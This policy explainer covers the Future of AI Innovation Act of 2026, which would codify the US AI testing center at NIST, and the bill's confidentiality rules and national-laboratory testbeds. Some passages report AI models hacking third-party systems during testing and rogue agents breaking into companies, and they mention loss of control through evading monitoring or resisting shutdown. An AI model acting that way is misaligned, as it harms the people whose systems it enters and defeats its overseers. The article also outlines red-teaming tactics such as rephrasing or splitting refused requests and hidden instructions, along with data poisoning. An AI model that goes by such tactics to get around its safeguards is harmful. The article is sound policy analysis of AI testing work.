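# The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 and the plan to write the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law

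## What is CAISI, and what would it mean to write it into law?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the United States government's main office for testing advanced AI models. Its staff look for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and for security flaws in the models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce. The office started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and since October 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has never passed a law establishing it under any of these names. A commerce secretary created it, and a later one could in principle abolish it.

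The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3952) would change that by giving the center a legal basis. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on 26 February 2026. The official text, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), lists three cosponsors: Maria Cantwell of Washington and John Hickenlooper of Colorado, both Democrats, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where Cantwell is the senior Democrat. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would also set up AI test facilities with the national laboratories, prize competitions, public datasets and a coalition of allied countries on AI standards. The same four senators sponsored a 2024 version, which never became law.

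### Why NIST measures and does not regulate

Congress founded NIST in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, to give American science and industry reliable weights and measures. Much of its work is still of this kind, such as keeping official time, supplying reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and writing test methods. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, describes NIST's work as "advancing measurement science, standards, and technology". Congress did not give NIST power over private companies. It cannot forbid a sale, impose a fine or make a company submit a product for testing. Federal agencies must follow certain NIST security standards for the government's own computers, but other offices enforce them.

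*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, draws a contrast with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles carrying dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards. If NIST had that job, it might design the dummy and write the crash test procedure, but carmakers could choose whether to use either. Roughly the same voluntary arrangement now applies to AI models.

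The case for giving CAISI no power to punish developers is that they will more readily hand over unreleased models for testing. But they can also refuse, or stop cooperating when the findings become awkward. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that in May 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, told an awards audience that people want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe, then added, "And we're not going to regulate it."

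The center works within the same limits. According to its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and leading unclassified evaluations of their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its staff also assess foreign models, including whether those from adversary countries contain backdoors (hidden ways in, or hidden behavior that a trigger sets off). Another task, closer to trade diplomacy, is to represent American interests abroad against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome.

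### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. Britain launched its own institute at the same time, and the two have worked together since.

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the American institute would become CAISI. NIST (2025) said President Trump had directed the change and confirmed that the center would stay inside the agency. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* described the new name as a reflection of the administration's move away from AI safety and toward rapid growth of the technology.

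The center's third name, CAISSI, followed in October 2026. On 29 September, Trump had signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Reuters was using the new name by 12 October (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

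The second renaming changed the center's stated purpose very little. In June 2025 NIST described it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The 2026 page repeats that sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI". Older work on the page still carries the CAISI label, as does most writing about the bill, which was introduced seven months before the order. The bill itself uses a slightly longer name, the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation.

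### What a statute adds

An office can exist without a law of its own because Congress usually legislates for departments and agencies in broad terms and lets the people who run them decide how to organize them. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had already added section 22A to the law that governs NIST, which directs the agency to do measurement research on AI and support voluntary standards for it. The commerce secretary therefore needed no new permission in 2023 to create an office at NIST, with its own name, staff and director, and pay for it from NIST's budget.

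The new office also did not need special powers to work with companies. Since the 1980s, federal laboratories have had general authority to sign CRADAs, standard agreements under which a government laboratory and a private partner do research together. The office's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, dates from February 2025 and is based on a CRADA, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

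The weakness of this arrangement is that one secretary's decision does not bind the next. The office was renamed twice in sixteen months, which suggests how easily an administration can rework it, and closing it would take a similar decision.

Codifying the center means putting it into a statute, so that its existence no longer depends on the secretary's choice. S. 3952 would do this by adding a new section, 22B, directly after the existing section on AI. The NIST director would have 90 days from enactment to establish the center. The new section would also set the center's name, mission and functions, and require yearly reports to Congress on the work of a supporting consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups. Lawfully abolishing the center or changing its statutory name would then take another act of Congress. Under the current text, the center "shall be known as" the Center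 for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, which would undo the October renaming.

The section orders the director to establish a center and does not mention the one that already exists. The director would presumably redesignate the current staff rather than start a second office, because the functions overlap heavily.

A statute can also have legal effects that a secretary's memo cannot. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, lets agencies withhold material that another statute specifically protects. The bill would extend that protection to whatever a company contributing to the center deems confidential. But codification would not guarantee that the center is staffed. An administration with no use for it could leave its posts empty without formally closing it.

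### Permission and money

MeriTalk wrote of efforts to "codify" the center, and Axios wrote that the bill would "authorize" it. In Congress, "authorize" has a narrower meaning. An authorization is a law that creates or permits a program and may cap its spending, but it doesn't provide any money. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that different committees write and that Congress normally passes for one year at a time.

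Suppose Congress authorizes an imaginary testing office at up to $30 million a year for two years. Its next three years might go like this:

| Year | Authorized ceiling | Appropriation | Available to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | None (expired) | $12 million | $12 million |

In the first year, no one owes the office the missing $20 million, because the ceiling permitted that funding but didn't require it. In the second year, the office still exists in law but has no money of its own, so its parent agency must either pay for it from general funds or let it go idle. In the third year, the office can spend what Congress appropriates even without a current authorization. This looks like a mistake but is quite common. House rules discourage such spending, but the House regularly waives them.

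CAISI's actual situation is closest to the third year. It has no authorizing statute but receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. S. 3952 would authorize the center, but the two sections on the center and the test facilities specify no amount, so they would neither cap the center's budget nor guarantee it any funding.

To become law, the bill must first win a vote in the Commerce Committee to send it to the full Senate. There, a bill generally needs either the consent of every senator or 60 votes out of 100 to end debate, and then a majority to pass. The House must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of both chambers override a veto. Few bills pass on their own, so sponsors often try to attach theirs to one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense policy bill. Bills that Congress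 has not passed by the end of its two-year term lapse, and the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Standards and tests

A standard here is an agreed technical specification or testing method. It is voluntary if no law requires anyone to follow it. Most US standards are voluntary, and private bodies write them. These standards development organizations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE, bring together companies, academics and officials to negotiate a text until they broadly agree. NIST staff contribute but have no deciding vote. A 1995 law directs federal agencies to use these standards where they can instead of writing their own.

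A voluntary standard can still become a requirement in practice if a large customer writes it into contracts, an insurer asks for it, or a legislature refers to it in a law. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework began in 2014 as optional guidance, and in 2017 an executive order required federal agencies to use it. This is why a center without enforcement powers can still have influence, and why companies care who drafts the first version of a standard.

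NIST can supply that first version as a "zero draft", a preliminary text that it prepares with public input and then offers to a standards organization as a starting point. Its AI Consortium, a group of outside organizations that dates from the AI Safety Institute, has a task group for a zero draft on AI testing and evaluation, according to *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates American standards work. Under the mission in S. 3952, the center would likewise help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, which standards organizations could then take up.

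NIST also publishes guidance under its own name, including draft practices for evaluating "uplift", which is how much an AI model helps a person do more than they already could. It is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. Uplift matters most for dangerous tasks. A model that recites textbook facts gives a trained chemist almost no uplift, but one that helps a novice troubleshoot might give a great deal.

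Testers measure such things in several ways. One is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the center and released in October 2026, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, and the best was about 67% accurate, FedScoop reported. Scale keeps the data private because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

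Red-teaming is less scripted. People or other AI systems play the attacker and try whatever might make a model misbehave, such as rephrasing a refused request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or hiding instructions in a document the model will read. The bill defines it as "structured adversarial testing efforts of an artificial intelligence system". Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but red-teaming is better at finding failures that nobody thought to write a question about. The bill calls the defensive side of this work blue-teaming, where specialists examine a system's security and suggest repairs for an organization that wants an independent review.

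This work would take place in testbeds, which the U.S. Senate text defines as facilities, "virtual or otherwise", equipped for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing. A testbed could be a laboratory where an AI system directs real instruments, or a simulated company network that an AI agent tries to break into. Replicable means that a second team could rerun the test under the same conditions and compare results, which is hard to do on a live system that changes from week to week. The bill emphasizes testing foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind general-purpose chatbots are one example. Some tests would involve weapons-related knowledge that the government keeps secret. The bill relies for these on the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which have supercomputers and clearance to do classified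 work.

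## What would the bill have the center do, and what powers would it lack?

Nearly all of the bill's provisions on the center are in Section 101, which would add a new section, 22B, to the law governing NIST. Section 22B states the center's mission in one sentence, lists 17 functions (A to Q), and sets rules on a consortium, technical standards, confidential material and foreign-controlled entities. A separate clause rules out any new enforcement power.

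### The mission

The bill would require the NIST director to establish the center within 90 days. Under the U.S. Senate text, the center would help companies and federal agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems". Some of its current work fits this description closely. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened draft guidance on uplift for comment on 24 November, and that guidance is a set of voluntary best practices for evaluators.

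The mission sentence mentions neither hands-on testing nor national security, so the authority to test unreleased models would have to come from the list of functions, mainly function A, which includes assessing AI systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) criticized the same mission sentence in the 2024 version of the bill. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared that version with a House bill from the same year, which would have given its center the broader mission of advancing the science of measuring whether AI is reliable, secure and safe. The Senate's narrower wording would not forbid testing, because the center's functions are part of the same law. But a director who wanted to do little testing could credibly cite that wording to justify concentrating on guidance.

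### The 17 functions

The functions are in no obvious order. By subject, they fall into roughly these groups:

| Subject | Functions | What the center would do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and metrics | A, F, G, Q | Assess AI systems, catalog and check existing metrics, coordinate testing research with allies, identify techniques that promote AI development |
| Security | B, C, D, J, L, O | Support red-teaming, set up blue-teaming, publish security tools and an incident toolkit, examine defenses against cyberattacks and weaknesses in the chip supply chain |
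| Weapons and similar hazards | K | Examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and energy-security threats |
| Synthetic content | E | Develop ways to detect, label and trace AI-generated material |
| Help to agencies and industry | H, I | Give agencies resources to run their own evaluations, hold meetings twice a year |
| Other | M, N, P | List occupations that need training, set data quality practices for science, examine uses of AI against fraud |

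Function A would let the center assess AI systems "using publicly available or voluntarily provided information". It could therefore test a Chinese model that anyone can download, or an American one that the developer offers, but it could not force developers to provide models or information. Under Function F, the center would catalog the metrics that industry and universities use and check whether they work. The checks matter because a high score on a set of chemistry questions, for example, may not mean that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory.

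The security functions are the most detailed. Under function C, the center would publish tools and guidance for people who maintain the systems on which developers train models. The dangers listed include data poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupted material into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Under function L, the center would write a toolkit on preparing for and recovering from cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, in consultation with the "Cybersecurity and Information Security Agency". No agency has that name, and the sponsors presumably mean the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

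Function K concerns safeguards against "unintended use" of AI for developing weapons and similar hazards. The wording is odd, because someone who asks a model for help with a nerve agent intends to use it that way. "Unintended" must mean unintended by the developer, and a committee could easily make this clearer.

Function E covers synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio and text that algorithms have generated or significantly changed. The center would develop methods for detecting such content and for tracing where it came from and who altered it, known as its provenance. One method is watermarking, which embeds hard-to-remove information about a file's origin. The center would also evaluate software designed for these tasks.

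The remaining functions have less to do with testing. The center would keep a list of high-priority occupations for AI training, in consultation with the secretary of labor. It would recommend minimum quality standards for the biological, chemical and other scientific data that developers use in training. It would also examine how federal agencies could use AI to fight fraud. These tasks may be worth doing, but it's hard to see why an office of model testers should do them. The center "shall carry out" all 17 functions, with no order of priority, and work on the occupations list would take employees' time away from evaluating models.

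In 2024, the Future of Life Institute had a different complaint about the list, that some of its verbs were indirect, such as "supporting" red-teaming and "coordinating" on testbeds. The institute wanted the center to be able to attack models itself, because companies are unlikely to have all the necessary expertise in-house. Function B of the 2026 bill keeps the indirect wording. "Assessing" in function A probably permits direct red-teaming, since attacking a system is one way to assess it, but the center could also satisfy function A with a few light assessments a year.

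The sponsors' summary goes slightly further than the bill's text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* promises "clear transparency documentation standards for AI systems", which would presumably cover what developers disclose about their models, but none of the 17 functions in the bill mentions such standards.

### Loss of control

The list also contains nothing specific on loss of human control, meaning cases in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it, for instance by evading their monitoring or resisting shutdown.

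Jake Taylor, who set up the center at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, recounted in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third-party systems during testing. These incidents became known in the summer of 2026, about five months after the senators introduced their bill, so the senators could not have had them in mind. But researchers had already discussed the general problem for many years.

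Some functions come close to covering AI systems that act outside their instructions. Function J concerns attacks on AI systems by outsiders, which is nearly the reverse problem. Function D includes work with industry on the reliability of AI systems, and a broad reading of "reliability" might include staying within instructions. The separate testbed program would look at "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", meaning whether a model can break into a network on its own, but finding out whether it would do so unasked needs different tests.

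The center could still work on control despite the omission. Its functions "include" the 17 on the list, so the list is open-ended, and function A is broad enough to cover almost any kind of assessment. But the center would have to do something about watermarking and training occupations, while a director could drop research on control without violating the statute.

### The consortium and the testing standards

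Within 180 days of enactment, the NIST director would also have to set up a consortium to support the center. Its members would come from universities, federal laboratories, civil society and companies of all sizes, including those that develop, deploy, evaluate and use AI. The director could presumably adapt NIST's existing AI Consortium.

The director would have to consult the consortium at least once a quarter, but would not have to take its advice. Section 22B has no rules for choosing members, how many seats industry may hold, or what to do when a member has a financial interest in a test method. Under the 2024 House bill, the consortium would have looked for gaps in the center's work and recommended how to fill them. The Future of Life Institute preferred that arrangement because the Senate bill gives its consortium only a general duty to help.

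The first report to Congress would be due within a year of enactment, and further reports would be due at least once a year after that. They would go to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. Each report would have to summarize what the consortium's members had contributed, but it would not have to list the models the center had tested or include what it had found.

Section 22B also directs NIST to support voluntary standards for testing the components of AI systems. It suggests six subjects, which the director may take up "as the Director considers appropriate":

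- the physical infrastructure for training models, including cloud computing
- the infrastructure for running them
- training data
- the data that evaluators use to test finished models
- fully or partly trained models, and products built on them
- tests in which people interact with the system

Including partly trained models is useful because most tests happen after training, when the developer is preparing a release and a serious problem is expensive to fix. A standard for testing at intermediate stages might help developers catch such problems sooner. But NIST would only "support and contribute to" the drafting of that standard.

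### Foreign-controlled entities

The bill would bar any entity owned, controlled or influenced by a "covered nation" from using any of the center's resources. It takes this term from a military purchasing law, which lists China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

A government could meet the test for control without exercising its power over the company, as long as it could do so through shares, contracts or a say in choosing the board. But that power must be able to lead to unauthorized access to classified information or disrupt a contract that requires such access. This requirement makes sense for a defense contractor but is harder to apply to a startup that has never handled classified information. The director would have to work out criteria with other agencies.

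The bill does not define "resources". The term presumably includes staff time, computing power and unpublished test sets, but it could hardly include guidance on a public website, which anyone can read. The ban would not stop the center from examining Chinese models, because it restricts only what these companies may use.

### Handing over an unreleased model

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in two months and offers it to the center first. The developer provides a version with the safeguards removed, its own test results, and a description of how the safeguards work. Developers frequently give the center models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets staff test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse to answer.

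Under section 22B, a developer alone would decide what to mark as confidential, and it could mark everything. It would not have to give reasons, and the center would have no procedure for disputing the label. Only the developer and the center could then have access to the material, with no exception for other agencies, outside contractors or committees of Congress. The clause would also keep the material from members of the consortium, which is sensible because some of them may be the developer's competitors.

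This would be a marked change for other agencies. When the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST wrote that evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, some of which can happen in classified settings. These evaluators also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the center convenes. For example, a government chemist from outside NIST can help judge whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work.

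Read literally, the bill would shut this chemist out whenever the developer claimed confidentiality, even if the developer wanted the chemist involved. Lawyers could probably find a way around this. For example, the chemist might join the center on loan, or the developer might give the second agency its own copy. Still, it's odd that a bill meant to strengthen the center would make its staff look for workarounds to do what they do now. The parallel clause for the testbeds is only a little wider, allowing access to all of NIST.

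The director could share "aggregated, deidentified information" with the public and other agencies. The bill does not define these words either. If "deidentified" means only that the center must remove personal details about users, the center could still publish results for a named model. If the center must also remove the names of the model and its developer, the public might learn only that some of the models tested last year had given dangerous answers. The Future of Life Institute asked Congress in 2024 to specify the first meaning, so that model names and version numbers could stay in, but the 2026 text does not do so.

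### What a journalist could obtain

A journalist can request the test files under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the center refuses. That law has nine exemptions, two of which are relevant to such a request.

Without the bill, the center would probably rely on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Under the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide*, the agency decides whether information is confidential by first asking whether the company customarily keeps it private. If not, the information isn't confidential. If so, the agency asks whether the government expressly or implicitly assured the company of confidentiality. If it did, the information is confidential. If it didn't, the information is still confidential unless the government had indicated that it would publish it.

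Our developer would do well under this test. Companies guard their unreleased models closely, and few would hand one over without a promise of secrecy. Until 2019, companies that had to submit information could generally keep it secret only by showing that disclosure would impair the government's ability to get information in future or cause them substantial competitive harm. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* describes the case that ended this requirement. A newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked how much each food store took in each year through the food stamp program. A trial judge found the predicted harm to the stores speculative and ordered the release. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because "confidential" in ordinary English means private or secret, whether or not disclosure would hurt anyone.

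Information that companies volunteered was even easier to protect. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, ruled that Exemption 4 protects voluntary submissions if the company does not normally make them public. So the material in our example would have had strong protection for more than thirty years before this bill.

The bill would add protection under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers information that another statute specifically shields. To qualify, a new statute must either leave the agency no discretion over withholding or specify particular criteria for withholding or particular types of information. It must also cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, as Section 22B does. The Department of Justice's *Congress Passes Amendment to Exemption 3 of the FOIA* explains that Congress added this citation rule in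 2009. A guide by the department notes that courts look mainly for an intention to prevent disclosure in the statute's own words. Those words are plain enough here that the clause would probably hold up in court.

The main change is that the developer, rather than the agency, would decide what is confidential. At present, agencies commonly notify a company before releasing its information and hear its objections, but the agency makes the final decision, which a judge can review. Under section 22B, the judge would have little to review beyond whether the developer had in fact called the material confidential. The exemption covers "confidential content, as deemed confidential" by the company, so the journalist could still argue that a document already on the company's website is not confidential content, whatever the company calls it. A judge might agree.

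The new exemption would also cover more than commercial or financial information. It would apply even if the center had warned the developer in advance that it intended to publish certain results, which today can defeat a claim of confidentiality. Since 2016, agencies have generally had to foresee some harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, but Congress excluded Exemption 3 from this requirement.

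It is unclear whether the center's own findings would count as "contributed" by the developer. The center's staff write the evaluation, so the developer has not contributed it in the ordinary sense. But a useful evaluation will quote the model's answers and describe its safeguards, and the developer could claim that it contributed those passages. In the worst case, the journalist would receive a report with most of its pages blacked out.

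### Should the developer decide what is confidential?

The best reason for the exemption from disclosure is that the center can get the material only if companies volunteer it, and a company that cannot be sure of secrecy may withhold its model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010), Congress writes such exemptions to assure companies that the government will not disclose what they submit, or will do so only in limited situations. Even the Future of Life Institute, which wanted a stronger center, considered the exemption appropriate while access to models remains voluntary.

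The developer may also understand its material better than a records officer. A log of failed tests might look harmless to an official, but a rival could learn from it how the company trained its model. If the official released the log, the rival would have read it by the time a court corrected the mistake. Giving the company the final say removes this risk and spares a small office from arguing over thousands of pages.

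Publishing a recipe for getting around a model's safeguards could clearly be dangerous. This common defense of secrecy is a reason for someone to keep the recipe secret, but it doesn't justify letting the developer decide what counts as one. The government has its own reasons to withhold such material, and can classify information that would damage national security.

The argument against the clause is that a developer wants to hide embarrassing results as well as protect its trade secrets, and the bill would let it use the same label for both. The developer would lose nothing by overusing the label, so a cautious company lawyer would put it on every page.

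This objection is stronger because Exemption 4 already covers most of what a developer can reasonably want to keep private. Besides certainty, the bill would add protection for material that an agency or a judge would otherwise have found not confidential. It's hard to see why the public should lose access to much of that. The Congressional Research Service also reported widespread concern that the growing number of special exemptions would lead agencies to withhold information they ought to share.

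Taylor's argument for public testing supports the same conclusion. He contrasted the hacking incidents with an OpenAI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check. He wants safety benchmarks to be public and interpretable so that outsiders can verify how a system performs. The center could keep its questions private, as Scale AI does with DualChem, and still publish scores for named models. Under section 22B, a developer could try to block publication by calling the scores confidential.

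The restriction on access within the government is harder to defend than the exemption from public requests. Other agencies are not the developer's competitors, and their staff already work under secrecy rules. If the center found that a model could disable a type of pump used in water plants, the officials who protect those plants would need to know which model and which pump. The Future of Life Institute proposed an exception for sharing information with agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security when national security requires it, but the sponsors did not add one in 2026.

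Congress wrote a more careful rule in a 2002 law that protects security information companies volunteer about critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and power grids. The company must expressly ask for protection, the Department of Homeland Security checks that the submission qualifies, and other officials may then use the information for security purposes. A similar rule for AI models would reassure developers almost as much as section 22B does, without letting them alone decide what qualifies for protection.

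Agencies must report every year which Exemption 3 statutes they used, how often, and roughly what they withheld. These reports would give the public one small check, since people could see if the center began to turn down nearly every request under section 22B.

### If the developer refuses, or ignores the result

A developer could decline testing without consequence under the bill and release its model on schedule. Section 22B does not require developers to submit models or wait before releasing them, and the testbed section states that it does not require anyone to disclose information. Outsiders might never learn that a developer had declined, because the bill does not require the center to publish its evaluations or a list of refusals.

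A developer that agrees to testing would still be free to disregard the results. If the center's staff found that rewording a question got a model to give usable help with a nerve agent, they could tell the developer, suggest a fix and test the model again, but they could not hold up the release. NIST mentioned "voluntary product improvements" when it announced the May agreements, and under the bill such improvements would remain voluntary.

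Under subsection (g), nothing in section 22B would give the director any enforcement authority that did not exist on the day before enactment. The director has no such authority over AI developers now, so the center would have none afterwards. The clause mainly guards against a future director or judge reading a power to compel into a word like "assessing".

The bill would not take powers away from anyone else. The Federal Trade Commission could still sue a company that lied to customers about safety, and an agency could still decline to buy a model that had tested badly, but they might not hear about the test. The 2024 House bill went further and barred federal and state governments from using information that a company had provided to regulate that company, a provision that the Future of Life Institute called "highly risky". S. 3952 has no such ban, but its limit on access would have some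 of the same effect because regulators cannot act on information they do not have.

The Trump administration has also kept to voluntary testing. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

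The bill has such varied support largely because it would give the center no enforcement power. The Senate Commerce Committee release includes praise from the Business Software Alliance and TechNet, which represent technology companies, and from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaign for safeguards. The trade groups would be unlikely to welcome compulsory testing, which some other proposals in Congress include. The Future of Life Institute said in 2024 that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what the center could achieve. The risk is greatest with the developers that most need testing, since a company that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to decline.

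## How would the testbeds at the national laboratories work?

Section 102 of the bill would create a testing program separate from the center. NIST and the Department of Energy would run it jointly, mostly using the department's national laboratories. Sections 103 to 105 would add a materials science project, rules on payment and a progress report.

The laboratories have people and machines that NIST lacks. According to the findings of a 2024 congressional bill, the 17 laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. Their clearance for classified work matters as much as their size, because a tester judging whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous has to know the right answer, which may be classified. Experts at meetings held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, made this point about nuclear risk. The forum's workaround is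 to study dangers that arise before anyone builds a weapon, such as the theft of nuclear material, which testers can examine with less secret knowledge.

### The tests

Under the U.S. Senate text, the head of NIST and the secretary of energy would have a year from enactment to establish the testbed program. They would coordinate with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and runs a pilot that gives researchers computing power and data for AI. The testbed program would help develop standards and encourage a "third-party ecosystem", presumably meaning independent organizations that test AI systems.

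Its staff would develop automated and reproducible tests where feasible. In an automated test, software sets the tasks and scores the answers, so no panel of experts is needed. The tests should come in versions that need high, medium and low amounts of computing, though the bill doesn't define these levels. A low-compute test might consist of a few hundred questions. A high-compute test might have an AI agent spend days trying to break into a simulated network, repeated enough times to estimate how often it succeeds.

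This is one of the better ideas in Section 102, because universities and small companies could afford the cheaper tests. But a cheaper test could underestimate a model's abilities, since an agent may fail in an hour at something it could do in a week. Someone would have to run both versions on the same models and check whether a low score on the cheaper test predicts a low score on the more expensive one. The laboratories have the computers to do this.

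The program would give priority to security, using classified testbeds at the laboratories "if necessary". The bill lists these subjects:

- autonomous offensive cyber capabilities
- cybersecurity weaknesses in AI software "and beyond"
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats
- any other capability that either the head of NIST or the secretary of energy considers necessary

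The bill calls all of these "security vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence systems", which is a little muddled, since a model's skill at hacking endangers other people's systems rather than the model itself. The last item is useful because either official could use it to add tests for loss of human control, which the center's list of functions omits. The two officials would also have to organize a hackathon, where participants look for security flaws in AI systems.

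A separate clause concerns models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, that could help someone create a pandemic or a biological weapon. Many of the usual tests would not work on these models. A tester can ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions and read the reply, but a sequence model may produce only a string of letters standing for a gene or protein. Checking whether the design works could require a dangerous laboratory experiment. The officials need only "take under consideration" whether the program's tests apply to such models, so they could consider this and do nothing more.

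### Companies that volunteer, and how Congress would judge the result

The two departments would also run a voluntary test program for companies that sell foundation models, or AI agents and robots that contain them. It would cover models that work with text, images, audio, video and software code. For example, a company that sells a warehouse robot controlled by a foundation model could ask the program to test whether a printed sign can make the robot ignore its operator.

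The bill sets no deadline for testing a product and does not guarantee the company a certificate, or even a written report. It also does not establish who would go first if more companies applied than the laboratories could handle. Large developers would presumably get in most easily, as they already have contacts in the government.

Within three years of the program's start, NIST and the Department of Energy would have to evaluate it and report to Congress. They would design their own metrics for how well the program had encouraged partnerships and how it had affected the use of AI in government and business. Neither metric would count the flaws testers had found or developers had fixed. If testers found a serious weakness and customers sensibly stopped using the product, the program could score worse on its effect on AI use.

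The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. If it took the full year to start, it would run for six years, and the evaluation could arrive as late as the fourth year after enactment. That would leave Congress about three years to decide whether to renew the program. The bill sets no end date for the center.

### The materials testbed

Section 103 would let the two departments use the program to advance materials science, energy storage and manufacturing with AI. In an autonomous laboratory, for example, AI might choose a recipe for a battery material, have a robot mix it, and use measurements of the result to choose the next recipe.

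The departments "may", but need not, create the "testbed to identify, test, and synthesize new materials" named in the heading. If they did, they would have to produce benchmark data, tools for comparing models and guides to good practice, and they could draw on existing federal manufacturing programs. Section 103 has no end date of its own but would probably lapse with the main program, on which it relies.

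### Who would pay

Section 104 would require a written agreement and reimbursement for any computers, testbeds or expertise that the laboratories provide to NIST, NSF or "any other applicable entities". The laboratories usually work for other agencies on similar terms, with the agencies paying for the staff time and equipment they use. The phrase "any other applicable entities" might also mean that companies would have to pay for their tests, which would make the program less attractive to small companies.

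Section 104 also states that neither the testbed provisions nor those on the center allow the secretary of commerce or the NSF director to use the funds of the Department of Energy or its laboratories. Without this rule, one agency could run its projects on another's supercomputers and leave the other agency to pay for them.

But the rule makes NIST pay for the laboratories' work without giving it any money to do so. If a classified test at a laboratory cost $1 million, ten such tests would use up the center's current annual budget. The Department of Energy could pay for its own share of the joint program, since the bill only stops Commerce and NSF from spending the department's funds. The amount of testing might therefore depend on how much the secretary of energy cared about it.

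Section 104 lets "the Secretary" waive reimbursement if this is necessary or appropriate for the missions of the Department of Commerce, but it does not specify which secretary. Section 102 defines the word as the secretary of energy for that section only, and the reference to Commerce's missions suggests the secretary of commerce. If so, the secretary of commerce could waive a debt that Commerce itself owed. The laboratory would then have to pay its staff out of its own funds, which seems to conflict with the ban on using the Department of Energy's money. A committee could fix this by naming the secretary.

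Section 105 would require one progress report to Congress, which would have to include the total value of the reimbursable agreements. The report would be due a year after enactment, the same deadline as for establishing the program, so it could arrive before the laboratories had tested anything.

### Could laboratory staff see the models?

Read literally, Section 102 would have laboratories test models that their staff could not see. Access to a company's confidential material "shall be limited to the contributing private sector person and the Institute", meaning the company and NIST. The national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, and contractors operate nearly all of them. As with the center, the company alone decides what is confidential, and it would almost certainly treat an unreleased model as confidential.

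The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, because they want the secretary of energy to run the voluntary test program jointly with NIST, and the same subsection allows the secretary to help release aggregated results. A judge might well therefore read the limit loosely. But a laboratory's lawyers might not let staff open a developer's files until a court had ruled.

There are ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. A company could leave the model unmarked and label only the documents that come with it, but the model would lose the bill's special protection from public records requests. NIST employees could run the tests on a laboratory's computers, but a nuclear scientist would still have to read the answers. The company could also make a separate agreement with the Department of Energy, but that would leave NIST out of a program meant to bring the two agencies together.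 The problem doesn't arise for models that anyone can download, because they are not confidential.

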